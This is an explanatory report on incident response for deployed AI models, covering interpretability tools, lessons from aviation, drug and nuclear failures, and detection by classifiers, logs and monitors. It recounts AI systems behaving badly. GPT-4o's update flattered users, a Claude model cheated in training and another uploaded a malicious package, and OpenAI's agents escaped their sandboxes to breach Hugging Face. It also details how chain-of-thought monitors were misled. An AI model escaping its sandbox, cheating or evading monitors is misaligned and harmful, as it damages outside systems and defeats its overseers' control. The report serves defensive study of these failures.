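# Interpretability in AI incident response: detecting, containing and fixing failures in deployed models

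## Model failures, the phases of response, and what can be read inside a model

Incident response means noticing a problem in a running system, limiting the harm, finding the cause, repairing it and checking the repair. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does from the numbers inside it. Operators of computer services practised incident response long before language models existed, and most of what they do needs no interpretability. But nobody wrote the rules a language model follows, so an engineer who wants to know why one misbehaved has no faulty line of code to look for.

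A model failure is harmful or unintended behaviour by the model itself. An outage is something else (the service stops answering), and so is a break-in by outsiders. During a model failure the servers are usually healthy and every calculation runs as it should; the trouble is what the model writes or does. Three examples:

- In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).
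- Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, cheated on a task while still in training, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).
- Claude Mythos 5, during a hacking exercise that a configuration error had left connected to the internet, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it, as Anthropic reported in September 2026.

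Only the ChatGPT update reached the public. Both Claude cases happened in training or testing, although the hacking exercise did touch real systems.

Operators respond to a failure in five phases. They *detect* it from complaints, logs or automatic monitors. They *contain* it by limiting the harm before the cause is known or fixed, for instance with a rollback, which returns the service to an earlier version of the model or its instructions. They *investigate* to find the root cause, the factor whose removal would have prevented this failure and would prevent others like it. Cutting the internet connection would have stopped the Claude Mythos 5 upload, but the open connection was not the root cause in this sense, because a model with the same tendencies could do similar damage the next time someone left a connection open. They *fix* the model, its instructions or its surroundings. Finally,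 they *verify* the repair by testing whether the failure is gone and whether anything else broke, then decide whether the model can go back to work. In practice the phases overlap, and operators return to investigating if verification fails.

### What a language model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers that combine and transform them, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

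A model's weights are the numbers that govern its computation. Training sets them, and they stay the same across conversations until the developer trains the model further. Its activations are the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text, and they are new for every text. A large model has billions of weights, and its activation for one token at one layer is typically a list of thousands of numbers.

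In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts language models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody has programmed it to choose one word over another, and nobody can say precisely why it does. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's description of these systems as "grown more than they are built".

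Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An operator can read this text like any other output, but a model can also use information in its activations that never appears there.

Black-box methods, the first of the two kinds, use only a model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning. Anthropic's investigation of the hacking exercise used several. The investigators read the chain of thought alongside the actions. They also cut transcripts off partway, inserted a question and collected the model's answer. Finally, they used resampling, which means re-running the model from a point in a recorded transcript, often after an edit, to see whether its behaviour changes. All of these methods have known weaknesses. For example, the model often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?", and an edited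 transcript never exactly reproduces the original situation.

A white-box method reads or changes a model's activations or weights. Most interpretability methods are white-box, so they work only for people with direct access to the model, as *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out. A developer can run them after an incident, but a business that rents the model over the internet generally cannot.

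White-box evidence is not necessarily better than black-box evidence. Anthropic's investigators had both kinds and most trusted the chain of thought and the answers to their questions, reasoning that researchers have the most experience interpreting those. They were less sure of their interpretability and resampling results.

### A direction for a concept

Much of interpretability relies on the working assumption that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. This assumption often holds.

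Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of thousands. A researcher collects flattering replies and plain ones, records the model's activations on each, and averages the two groups. Say the flattering average is (1.6, 1.3, 0.5) and the plain average is (1.0, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting one from the other gives

d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

and this is the direction for flattery. To score a new activation, h = (2, 1, 3), the researcher multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, an operation called the dot product:

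h · d = (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) + (3 × 0) = 2.0

A different activation, (−1, 0.5, 3), scores −0.2. The flattering average scores 2.0 and the plain average scores 1.0, so a cut-off halfway between them, at 1.5, flags h but not the other activation. No single number in h stands for flattery, and its largest number, 3, contributes nothing to the score.

The same arithmetic can be used to intervene on the model. Subtracting 2.0 × d from h leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3), which scores zero. If the model then continues from the altered activation and its reply is less flattering, the direction played some part in the flattery.

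Without that test, a high score shows only a resemblance to the flattering examples. Those examples may also have been more cheerful, so that d partly tracks cheerfulness, or the later layers may not use the direction at all. Concepts can also overlap. Three numbers allow only three directions at right angles to one another, so a model that uses them to represent more than three concepts must let some directions overlap. Suppose gratitude has the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6). A strongly grateful reply with no flattery in it might have the activation (3.2, 0, 2.4), which scores 1.92 for flattery and sets off a false alarm. Researchers call this packing of many concepts into fewer numbers superposition, and according to Amodei it slowed the field's progress for a while.

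### Four families of tool

The tools that come up most in work on model failures fall into four families.

- Probes are small classifiers that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations, and the flattery score with its cut-off is about the simplest one possible. Neel Nanda, who heads a team at Google DeepMind working on interpretability, told 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to this "really simple, really boring technique".
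- Feature dictionaries, chiefly sparse autoencoders (SAEs), are an answer to superposition: an SAE re-expresses an activation as a few active features out of many, which people then try to label. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and it was still developing variants of the method in June 2026, as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows.
- Translators turn an activation into words, either single words (the "lenses") or whole paragraphs, which is what natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce. The template lens that Anthropic used on the hacking exercise is a direct relative of the toy example, since it measures how strongly an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.
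- Interventions change a model's activations as it runs, and the commonest is steering, which adds a chosen direction or removes one. Anthropic once amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

NLAs translate activations into text that looks much like plain testimony. Researchers have no correct translations to compare this text against, so they cannot train an NLA by marking its output right or wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead trains two copies of the model together. One copy receives an activation h and writes a description. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to shrink the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². If the rebuilt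 activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the original's information. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation every time and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can get a good score without being true or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and by penalising drift. In one test, the model was partway through a rhyming couplet about a hungry character and a carrot, and the NLA's description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such inventions usually fit the general theme of the text but get the specifics wrong, so they look for recurring themes in the descriptions and check them by other means.

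One such check used the same couplet. At the end of the first line, the description already mentioned a rabbit, the word the model later rhymed with. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and steered the model with the difference between them. This worked about half the time, and sometimes gave lines like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This suggests the description had captured only part of what the output depended on.

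### Three grades of understanding

Someone who claims to understand a model failure may mean that they can predict when the behaviour occurs, that they know which input or factor in training causes it, or that they know the mechanism, the internal steps that lead from the input to the behaviour.

A fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic studied before release, shows that predicting a failure, finding its cause and explaining its mechanism are different things. The model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. A tester who had collected enough of these prompts might have learned to predict which others would trigger the fault without knowing why. The cause was in the training data, where some examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. Nobody fully explained how the weights turned small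 cues in a prompt into a Russian reply. The researchers did see part of the process, because NLA descriptions referred to the coming language well before the model wrote in it, and this led them to the faulty data.

Here a partial view of the mechanism helped to find the cause. Investigators can often find a cause without such a view, by editing the text and counting the results to establish which input matters. One of the prompts that drew a Russian reply mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed it to champagne, the reply still came out in Russian, which ruled out the most obvious explanation. In the hacking exercise, Anthropic's investigators added a line to the transcript stating flatly that a host was live on the public internet, then resampled. The model did not upload its package by the original route in any of the new runs, whereas weaker hints had barely changed what it did.

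This knowledge is also limited, because an experiment of this sort tests only the factors and situations that somebody thought to include. Anthropic could say what would have stopped Claude Mythos 5 in that transcript, but when it searched the model's training for the origin of the slanted reasoning, it found no single root cause. Knowing the mechanism might show whether the same internal steps are at work in situations that no one has tested. This is the best reason to want it, though so far the benefit is more hoped for than demonstrated.

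### Three answers to the central question

How much of incident response can an operator do without understanding what happened inside the model, and should anyone return a model to service without that understanding?

Engineers who run online services restore the service first and explain the failure later. OpenAI did this with the flattering update. After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's system prompt late on a Sunday night, began a full rollback on the Monday, and then worked on the explanation. Its early assessment was that several training changes had combined to cause the failure, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI cited no readings of the model's activations. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that shares its title with OpenAI's account, Simon Willison (2025) compared that account to a good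 outage postmortem, the review engineers write after a service goes down. Restoring first works only if somebody notices the failure and an earlier version behaves acceptably. Concealed cheating is harder to notice than flattery, and a rollback can't remove a tendency that every earlier version shares.

Amodei's essay gives a very different answer, at least for the most powerful systems. He argued that developers who cannot see a model's mechanisms cannot predict its harmful behaviours or rule them out. Behaviour is especially poor evidence about deception, since a deceptive model would behave well when watched; he compared relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wrote that systems central to the economy and national security will act with so much autonomy that it is "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He hoped for something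 like a medical scan, which doctors use to diagnose a patient and then to check whether treatment has worked. In incident response, this would cover investigating a failure, fixing it and verifying the fix. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Its interpretability team has since shifted from full reverse-engineering towards nearer-term safety work, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

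Orgad and colleagues similarly argue that interpretability is necessary to fully establish alignment, meaning that a model's aims match what people intend. They also write that standard evaluations detect failures but cannot explain where they come from. This is right about mechanisms, but it goes too far as a claim about causes if it covers black-box work in general, because resampling is a black-box method that does identify causes. Orgad and colleagues concede that prompting and further training often work better than interpretability methods for changing what a model does.

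Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability is one imperfect layer of protection among several. He used to hold something close to Amodei's position. He still accepts that a capable deceptive model could say whatever its overseers want to hear, but he thinks people who make this argument forget to hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools also have errors, superposition makes their results harder to read, and a search that finds no sign of deception may have missed it. He told 80,000 Hours that developers need a portfolio of methods. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said his team had given up on complete reverse-engineering in favour of work that it can test on current models. He cited a case at Anthropic where simple steering had done better than more elaborate techniques.

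Combining monitors helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. In tests, Anthropic found that new monitors that read the chain of thought would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 upload, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors relied on that text. A monitor that reads activations might have done better, or the activations might have reflected the same mistake.

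## How aviation, medicine, nuclear power and computing respond before the cause is known

Aviation regulators, drug makers and reactor operators have all had to act on failures they could not yet explain. Official investigators later reconstructed many of these cases, so we can see when the harm stopped, when someone found the cause, and what the people in charge relied on when they let the system run again. In the four cases below, these events were sometimes months or years apart.

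| Case | First harm | Harm contained | Cause known | Return to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 batteries | 7 January 2013 | 16 January 2013 | Only in part | 26 April 2013 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 29 October 2018 | 13 March 2019 | In stages, 2018 to 2020 | 18 November 2020 |
| Contaminated heparin | November 2007 | January to February 2008 | 19 March 2008 | Other suppliers continued, with new tests from March 2008 |
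| Three Mile Island | 28 March 1979, about 4:00 a.m. | Leak stopped about 6:20 a.m. | Official report, October 1979 | Never |

### Boeing 787 batteries, 2013

The Boeing 787 carries two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model. On 7 January 2013 one caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, after the passengers had left. Four days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a review of the aircraft's critical systems but let the fleet keep flying. On 16 January a battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 climbing over Japan. The crew landed twenty minutes after the first warning, and four passengers suffered minor injuries on the evacuation slides. Both airlines stopped flying their 787s that day. The FAA then grounded American 787s until operators modified the battery system or took other action it approved, and regulators elsewhere did much the same.

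The grounding stopped the harm nine days after the first fire, when nobody knew why the batteries were failing, and investigators never fully found out. The Boston fire began with a short circuit inside a single cell, which overheated and set off the neighbouring cells, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). The investigators ruled out overcharging, outside heat and several other explanations, but they could not determine what had caused the short circuit, partly because the fire had destroyed the evidence. Possible causes included wrinkles in the cell's windings, metal debris from welding and heat building up inside the battery. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) also left the mechanism of the second failure undetermined, and added cold weather to the possible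 causes.

By then the 787 had been flying again for more than a year. The FAA approved Boeing's plan for a redesigned battery system on 12 March 2013 and the finished modifications on 19 April, and its order requiring them took effect on 26 April. The redesign worked at three levels:

- To make a cell less likely to fail, Boeing isolated each cell electrically, narrowed the battery's voltage range and changed the manufacturing tests.
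- To stop one failing cell from setting off the next, it put more insulation between the cells and added vents to the battery case.
- To protect the aircraft if a battery failed anyway, it sealed the case inside a stainless steel enclosure with a duct to the outside. Pressure from a failing battery breaks a thin metal disc, and the heat and gas leave the aircraft.

The changes to the cells depended partly on a guess about the cause, but the enclosure did not, because it handles heat and gas wherever they come from.

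The fix was soon tested on 14 January 2014, when a cell vented in a 787 parked at Narita, near Tokyo. The other seven cells kept producing normal voltage, and the enclosure sent the escaping electrolyte overboard. Boeing had not eliminated the fault, but this time it damaged only one cell and endangered nobody. The journalist Christine Negroni reported that Norihiro Goto, the chairman of the Japanese board, told reporters, "Maybe we have not found the cause but we have a workable solution".

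Engineers had to know how a failing cell behaves before they could build a steel enclosure to contain it. The enclosure addresses only some of the consequences of a failure. The Japan Transport Safety Board pointed out that when a cell vents, a switch called a contactor tends to open and disconnect the whole battery, which is the aircraft's main backup if several other power sources fail. The enclosure cannot prevent this disconnection, and the board asked the FAA to assess the risk separately.

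The investigators also explained why nobody had foreseen the failures. Boeing had used service records from a different type of industrial cell to estimate that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had two such failures in under 52,000 hours. Boeing had also concluded from a single test in November 2006 that a short circuit would not spread from cell to cell. In that test, the battery maker, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one cell, and the neighbouring cells only warmed up. The test battery lacked the ground wire that the batteries on the aircraft had. When the Japanese investigators ran the test with and without the wire, the failure spread through the battery only when the wire was connected.

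The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* does identify a root cause of a kind: Boeing failed to design for the worst effects of an internal short circuit, and the FAA failed to notice the gap when it certified the aircraft. Correcting these failures would have prevented the Boston fire and others like it, even though the physics of the short circuit remained unknown.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2020

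Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Within days, evidence suggested that a faulty sensor reading had made the flight-control software push the nose down. On 7 November the FAA ordered pilots to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser, the movable surface on the tail that controls pitch, began to move by itself. The agency called this an interim measure, and the MAX kept flying. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa.

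The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March. The FAA (2020) said it waited until satellite tracking data and physical evidence from the crash site indicated a potential link between the two accidents. The Independent reported, from a review by the Transportation Department's inspector general, that FAA engineers in Seattle had already recommended a grounding because the accidents looked similar. One made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. According to CNN (2023), the inspector general found that waiting for detailed data matched the FAA's usual processes, and called those processes outdated. The engineers had the better argument, because a grounding requires evidence that another crash is too likely, and evidence of a shared mechanism is only one kind.

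Returning the MAX to service took 20 months and required a much fuller account of what had gone wrong. The software at fault, MCAS, relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. While that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots released the switch they were using to correct it. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so the commands added up until the pilots could no longer counter them with the other controls. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but the warning that they disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator. On the Lion Air aircraft, the sensor MCAS used was a miscalibrated replacement.

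Boeing could fix each of these faults separately. The new software compares both sensors, activates MCAS only once for each high reading, and stops it before the pilots lose control of the aircraft's pitch. A wider review also found an extremely unlikely fault in the flight-control computers that would have required the pilots to respond quickly, so Boeing added a monitor that shuts down erroneous commands.

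The FAA flew its certification tests in the week of 29 June 2020, finished auditing the software on 14 September, approved the design on 17 November and lifted the grounding a day later, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). The Ethiopian investigation was still open, but the FAA had spent more than 60,000 staff hours on its review and had an explanation detailed enough to specify the changes and test them. It also did not rely on the explanation alone, because the limit on MCAS leaves pilots in control even if the software activates wrongly for an unforeseen reason.

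### Contaminated heparin, 2007 to 2008

Heparin is a blood thinner extracted from pig intestines. In November 2007 children on dialysis at a hospital in St Louis began to have sudden allergic-type reactions. Baxter, which had made their heparin, recalled nine lots on 17 January 2008. Patients given heparin from other lots continued to react, so in February Baxter suspended production of its multi-dose vials, and at the end of the month it extended the recall to nearly all its heparin. Baxter supplied about half of the heparin used in the United States, and surgery and dialysis depend on the drug. A total recall on the first day would have been safer for patients who could get another product, but it could have caused a shortage that killed others.

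All this happened before anyone knew what was in the vials. In early March the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it had found a heparin-like contaminant and published two laboratory methods for detecting it. On 19 March it identified the substance as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered form of a common joint supplement. The standard tests had missed it because they measured how well a sample prevented clotting, and the contaminant also prevented clotting.

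The agency never established how the contaminant had entered the supply chain, but manufacturers could use the new tests to screen heparin without knowing this. They did need to know what the contaminant was. A different adulterant that imitated heparin in both the old and new tests could still have gone undetected.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. About two hours and 22 minutes later, according to BTW Media, operators stopped the leak by closing a second valve downstream. By then the core was overheating, and part of it melted.

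During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the relief valve was shut. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, and had no connection to the valve's actual position. The Commission also found that the plant's owners had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. The light they added in response to that incident made the 1979 accident worse by misleading the operators about the valve's position.

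The operators had better evidence. The pipe downstream of the valve was hotter than normal, water was collecting in the sump of the reactor building, radiation there was rising, and the pressure of the cooling water was falling. All of these readings depended on where the water had actually gone, although none measured the valve directly.

Closing the second valve did not require anybody to know why the first had stuck. It required them to realise that it was open.

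### Restoring computer services first

OpenAI followed the usual rule for online services when it rolled back the flattering update first and explained it afterwards. Suppose a shop updates its payment software at noon, and by 12:05 one payment in ten is failing. The engineer on duty restores the old version, watches the payments recover, and only then looks for the faulty code. Restarting a machine without saving its logs and memory, though, may erase the only record of what went wrong.

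Break-ins are harder, because the old version may contain the same flaw that let the attacker in. The standard American guidance on them is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Special Publication 800-61. NIST (2025) announced its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), on 3 April 2025. The previous edition, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and a review that feeds into the next round of preparation. That suited a time when incidents were rare and most ended within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new edition divides the work into six functions that run alongside one another. Organisations *govern*, *identify* and *protect* against their risks all the time, and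 they *detect*, *respond* and *recover* when something happens. They are supposed to pass on lessons as soon as they learn them.

Nelson and colleagues ask responders to balance recovery against the need to investigate or to watch what the attacker does, rather than putting recovery first in every case. They warn that watching is dangerous because the attacker may reach other systems in the meantime. They define containment as preventing an incident from expanding, and say it can be partly automatic, such as when an infected machine is cut off from the network. Responders should consider how long each measure is meant to last. They might have to remove an emergency workaround within hours and a temporary one within two weeks. Recovery can begin before the response ends.

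The guidance is stricter about the last step. Before a restored system returns to production, its operators should look for remaining traces of the attack and fix the root causes. They may be unable to do this if a highly sophisticated attacker has broken in and nobody has discovered the full extent of what the attacker did. In that case, Nelson and colleagues write, it may be necessary to replace the hardware of every compromised system. This is expensive, but it works against hidden changes to the old machines whether or not anyone finds them.

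Many model failures would fall outside this guidance. It defines an incident as something that, without lawful authority, threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that breaks a law or a security policy. A chatbot that flatters its users may not meet that definition, though the package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded probably does.

### How far the pattern holds

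The measures that eventually contained these failures did not depend on a full explanation. The MAX is the clearest case. In November 2018 the FAA issued a procedure based on a partly correct theory of the first crash, but a second aircraft later crashed. The grounding in March 2019 would have stopped further crashes whatever their cause.

But containment does require knowing how far a problem extends and having a safe state to put the system into. Baxter's first recall failed because it covered only nine lots of heparin, and other lots were also bad. Aircraft have a safe state, because a parked aircraft can't crash. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling and working instruments. Withdrawing a drug can harm patients. Switching off an AI model is the equivalent of parking the fleet, and how safe that is depends on who has come to rely on the model.

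Returning a system to service requires more than shutting it down. The FAA let the MAX fly again because it could explain the failure and test a redesign against that explanation. It let the 787 fly again because the new enclosure would contain a battery failure whichever suspected cause was right. Online services often go back to an earlier version with a good record instead. This requires no explanation or new barrier, but it assumes that the old version lacks the fault and that the conditions it runs in have not changed. The Narita incident supports the barrier approach, but only weakly, because it involved one vented cell on a parked aircraft. The contactor problem shows that a barrier stops only the kinds of harm its designers considered, so they need to identify the plausible effects of a failure as well as its plausible causes.

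Three Mile Island suggests that instruments should measure the state that matters, not a command or some other stand-in for it. The heparin case fits the same rule, because clotting activity was a stand-in for purity. The Lion Air crash suggests a second rule, that a direct measurement is worth having only if somebody can check it against cases where the answer is known. The sensor measured the right quantity, the angle of the airflow, but gave wrong readings. Before the MAX returned, the FAA made operators test both sensors on every aircraft with a fixture that held the sensor's vane in position, so that technicians could verify the reading.

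### Where AI models differ

Plans for AI incidents mostly borrow from these fields. *AI incident response plans*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adapts the six traditional stages of a security response, from preparation to lessons learned, to AI. It recommends keeping a failed system out of operation until reviews confirm that the incident can do no further harm. This is hard to confirm for complex models because, as the article notes, it can be difficult to pinpoint where an error occurred. The plans are also unfinished, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective areas for work. More than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society contributed to that agenda.

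Much of the difficulty is that a language model has no design documents at the level where it fails. Boeing's engineers could find the rule that reactivated MCAS after five seconds because a person had specified it. They could then replace it, and auditors could check the new code against the written requirements. AI investigators do have an advantage over the battery investigators. The short circuit at Boston destroyed the cell it happened in, whereas a developer who has kept the model's weights and the transcript can resample the failure a thousand times.

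Copies of a model are also more alike than any two aircraft parts. X-ray scans of 787 batteries showed small differences between cells, so a defect might affect one cell but not another. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so an input that makes one copy misbehave will tend to make the others misbehave too. A failure rate estimated from ordinary use can therefore be badly wrong once a particular kind of request becomes popular. Redundancy also helps less, because two copies of one model may well make the same mistake. Boeing made MCAS safer by comparing two sensors, which are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same moment. However, a company serving a model from its own computers can withdraw every copy at once, often by a rollback, though it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded.

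Repairs to AI models are also less predictable. Boeing's engineers could state what each change to the MAX was meant to do and which parts of the system it touched, and checking the result still took more than a year. Further training can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, as OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did. This makes it attractive to treat AI as the 787 was treated, by leaving the suspect component as it is and building something around it. Cutting off a model's internet access is the closest equivalent to the 787's steel enclosure. Unlike a lithium cell, however, a capable model working on a task may try every route open to it, including one left open by mistake, as in Anthropic's hacking exercise. An AI barrier has to hold against many more plausible causes than the battery enclosure did.

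The instruments for examining models are also at an earlier stage. A chain of thought may not match the computation behind a model's action, just as the light at Three Mile Island did not match the position of the valve. Probes and NLAs are attempts to read that computation directly, but their readings can be hard to check. Technicians working on the MAX could set the vane to a known angle and see whether the sensor agreed. Researchers can do the equivalent for some properties of a model, such as the language it is about to write in. Doing so for deception is much harder, because they have few cases in which they know for certain that a model was deceiving someone.

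Finally, a test of a model can give the wrong result even when the testers have copied the real conditions well, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This problem is known as evaluation awareness. The 2006 battery test missed the danger because the set-up lacked a wire, and adding the wire corrected the result. With evaluation awareness, there may be no single change to the set-up that corrects the result.

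## Detecting failures from outputs, logs and written reasoning

### Complaints from users and outsiders

The easiest way for an operator to learn that a model has failed is through a complaint. To act on it, the operator needs a stored copy of the conversation and a record of the model version and system prompt. Complaints usually arrive hours or days after the harm, and people mostly complain about things they dislike. They may not report flattery, because it can please the person it misleads. Users' ratings probably helped teach GPT-4o to flatter.

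An agent, a model that works through a long task with tools, may run with no user watching. Anthropic says the test runs in which Claude models entered real systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. When no user is watching, a complaint has to come from whoever is harmed. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test machines and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's own first alert to 19 July. OpenAI staff connected the two events a day later.

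### Output classifiers

An output classifier scores text for a type of content, such as malware, and can block it before it reaches anyone. It works in real time and needs only the current conversation. After its incidents, Anthropic ran the cyber classifiers from its public models on three of the transcripts. Every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored the model's actions alone, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session. (The scores for actions came from a probe, so that part of the result is not purely black-box.)

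This was only a partial success, because the classifiers would have stopped a properly sealed exercise just as quickly. They recognise subject matter but can't tell whether a model has gone beyond what its operator allowed, so Anthropic leaves them off in hacking tests. Hugging Face ran into the same limitation while cleaning up, when its responders tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked their requests, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The responders switched to GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights that they could run on their own machines.

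### Logs of actions and network traffic

A useful log records each command and its result, the credentials the model used, the addresses it contacted, the run and the model version. Simple rules can then raise an alarm within seconds. For example, if a test machine is supposed to have no internet access, any connection to a public address is a fault, regardless of why the model made it.

Haldar points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* that the model must not be able to alter the log. He also suggests that ordinary monitoring of traffic in and out of the test machines would have been the obvious precaution at OpenAI. It might have helped, but the agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a package server that the test machines were allowed to contact, so their requests to it could easily have passed for normal traffic. The strange destinations would have shown up more clearly in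 the server's own outgoing connections.

Logs can also record the effects of a model failure without making the failure itself clear. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the package server as a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July heavy agent activity brought the server down. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the problem as an outage and a security flaw, which it was, but missed the model failure behind it. The agents had a new message board by 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Unusual activity involving the package server's credentials triggered the alert on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet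 access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

### Monitors that read actions and reasoning

A monitor here is a second language model that reads a transcript and judges whether the first model did something wrong. An action monitor reads the commands and their results, while a chain-of-thought monitor reads the written reasoning, often together with the actions, so the operator has to store that reasoning too. Either kind can run live, checking each action before it takes effect, or offline on stored transcripts. Offline monitoring is easier to run at scale but finds harm only after it has happened.

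Reading a model's reasoning can help because its actions are often ambiguous. A model that does badly on a test may lack the ability or be failing on purpose, and its answers may look the same either way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that prompting a model to think out loud moves more of the relevant computation into ordinary language. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

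Anthropic tested both approaches on the three incident transcripts. The action classifier, taken from the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, checks each proposed action before it runs unless a rule already allows it. The offline monitor was a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a second filter.

| Model in the incident | Actions the auto-mode classifier would have denied | Offline monitor with reasoning | Offline monitor without reasoning |
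|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | No figure published |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident once the model wrote about the harm | Flagged nothing |

A denial in auto mode stops one action but lets the agent continue, so what the agent does next matters as much as the percentage. In a limited number of re-runs, Mythos 5 often tried a simple variation and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target. The internal model rarely continued after a denial, but it received so few denials that auto mode might not have prevented the harm. Anthropic suggests there were so few because this run looked unusually like a normal exercise, and the classifier was instructed not to block normal exercises.

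### How reasoning can persuade a monitor

The offline monitor did worse on Mythos 5 when it could see the model's reasoning. Uploading a malicious package to a simulated repository is part of the exercise, but uploading it to the public one is an attack because that repository serves real users. The monitor had only the transcript to tell which had happened. To flag the upload, it had to discount both the instructions, which stated that Claude had no internet access, and the model's talk of a simulation, based on details scattered through the tool results. Those details presumably counted for more when the reasoning was removed.

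Mythos 5 showed a similar effect. When Anthropic gave separate copies of the model individual tool results from the incident, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. A monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning can therefore make the same mistake as the model if that reasoning is wrong or biased, even if the model isn't trying to fool the monitor.

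Deleting the reasoning from the monitor's input would not solve this. In the case of the internal research model, the monitor found nothing to flag in the commands and results, perhaps because they did not make the harm obvious. It caught the incident only because the model's reasoning described the damage. It would be sensible to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and review anything that either version flags, although this would require more computation and produce more false alarms.

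The written reasoning of OpenAI's agents was often more open about what they were doing than Mythos 5's. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". Reasoning like this makes failures much easier for a monitor to detect. OpenAI found that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

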